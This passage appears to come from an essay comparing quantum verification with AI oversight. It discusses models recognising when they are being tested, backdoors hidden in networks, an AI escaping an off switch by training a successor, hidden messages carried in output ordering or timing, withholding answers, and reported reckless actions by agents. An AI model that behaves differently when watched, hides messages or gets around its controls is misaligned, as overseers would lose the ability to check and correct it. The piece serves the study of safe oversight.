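AI models can often recognise a test, which Broadbent's prover can't do. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation came from a benchmark or from a system in production. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within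 each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

Suppose a model scores 0.89, and its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width. If it misbehaved only when a task looked very much like real use, it could misbehave in 28 percent of real tasks but only 1 percent of tests. In Broadbent's protocol, the two percentages would have to be equal.

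The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, which doesn't show that they do so unprompted or act on it. A model might also answer dishonestly, and public transcripts may differ from a company's real traffic. Among real transcripts, which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, and every model rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use. Some of the measured ability may therefore come from differences in style.

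Other evidence shows that models' ability to recognise tests already affects safety testing. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests for scheming. During the training of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent. Anthropic said it withheld full results from three scenarios that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail and other serious crimes because the model often remarked that it was in a test, so the company didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of another leading model because the model made such remarks too often.

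A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did, so counting the remarks is not enough. Researchers can instead look for signs of recognition inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a simple classifier that could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal states of each of the six models studied. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such signals changed how the models behaved in safety tests.

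Making tests more realistic has been difficult. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the ratings after they replaced the last nine messages.

Broadbent's variant with EPR pairs suggests a different solution, which is to choose the tests after the work is done. An overseer could let an AI complete its real tasks and then check a random sample, much as Chen and colleagues' verifier samples the prover's answers. The AI could not identify which tasks would be checked while working on them, because the overseer would not have chosen them yet.

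Checking a random sample of an AI's tasks works only if the check comes before any harm is done and rare failures are tolerable. Rare cheating doesn't change a quantum verifier's verdict, but one harmful act by an AI in 10,000 tasks may be a disaster, and a small random sample would probably miss it.

### From behaviour to inner workings

Rigidity works in the CHSH game because quantum mechanics allows essentially one optimal strategy. Neural networks in general have no such property. Some differences between networks are harmless, such as swapping two neurons along with all their connections, which leaves behaviour unchanged, much like the changes of description in the rigidity theorem. But if two networks have the same perfect test score, one of them might still respond dangerously to a secret 128-bit input. The chance that a trillion random tests would include that input is about 3 in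 10²⁷.

A quantum device could also contain a hidden response to some unusual question, but the protocols never include one, because the real computation uses the same kinds of messages as the tests. Inferring a system's inner workings from its behaviour therefore depends on tests that look like real work, which overseers of AI don't yet have. Aaronson describes alignment as a problem of predicting what a model will do on inputs unlike those in its training. Any model that a reputable company releases will have given the right answers in testing, but there are hardly any theorems about what it will do afterwards.

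Unlike a quantum verifier, an overseer with access to a network's weights can read all of them, but this may not reveal hidden behaviour. In the interview with Filan, Aaronson described work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on hiding a "backdoor", a strange response to a secret input, in a network with two layers. According to their proof, finding the backdoor from the weights is as hard as finding a large group of mutually connected dots that someone has hidden in a random graph, a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. Aaronson later noted that other researchers had found technical problems with the paper. He also said that developers could use a backdoor as a secret off switch, though an AI might get around it by training a successor that lacks it.

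Paul Christiano's "no-coincidence" conjecture would give overseers something weaker than rigidity. A random neural network with 20 input bits and ten output numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, has about a million possible inputs, and about a thousand of them should make all ten outputs negative. A network with no such input would be a remarkable coincidence. Christiano conjectures that a short certificate could distinguish this network from a random one with, say, 99 percent confidence. If "all negative" stood for a catastrophic action, such certificates could help to show that no input triggers it. Aaronson is sceptical, because a network might have this property for reasons too complicated for any short certificate to capture.

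### A checker that people can trust

*Verifying Computations without Reexecuting Them* opens with a claim from 1991 that "a single reliable PC" can monitor a group of supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software. The requirement that the PC be reliable is easy to meet in the quantum protocols, because the verifier runs a fairly simple program on an ordinary computer.

A program that checks formal proofs can be similarly simple, but the computer it runs on might still fail. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that a program never writes to part of memory assumes that the cells behave normally, so the program could still change that part through Rowhammer. Running the checker on a separate computer from the AI removes this particular risk.

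People are much harder to trust as checkers, because an AI might persuade them of something false. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an online essay, proposes preventing people from seeing the AI's messages. The AI is sealed off and communicates only with a verifier program, which tells people only whether the AI has proved a formal claim. The essay acknowledges that the verifier must be free of bugs and that the questions must be defined mathematically.

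This design is less useful when people need more than a yes or no, such as an entire computer program. Many programs may meet the same specification, and the AI could choose one that serves its own purposes. Even harmless-looking choices can carry a hidden message. For example, ten functions can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so their order can encode 21 bits. The essay's solution is to ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest valid programs, which leaves the AI no choice. People can find this program through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valid program shorter than 1,000 characters exists. But a "no" requires a proof that no such program exists, and producing that proof could take far more work than writing a program that meets the specification.

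The AI could also refuse to answer some questions to influence what people ask or build next. The essay describes this as a potentially fatal problem, because people may be unable to tell whether an AI is withholding an answer or doesn't know it. The timing of an answer could also carry information, but releasing every answer after the same delay would prevent this.

A correct answer also reveals little about an AI's aims or what else it did to get the answer. The quantum verifier can ignore this because its prover only returns messages, but AI agents often have access to other people's files and computers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states suggest it is aware of overstepping. In its assessment of the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the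 risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. An overseer who checked only whether an agent had completed its task could miss such actions.
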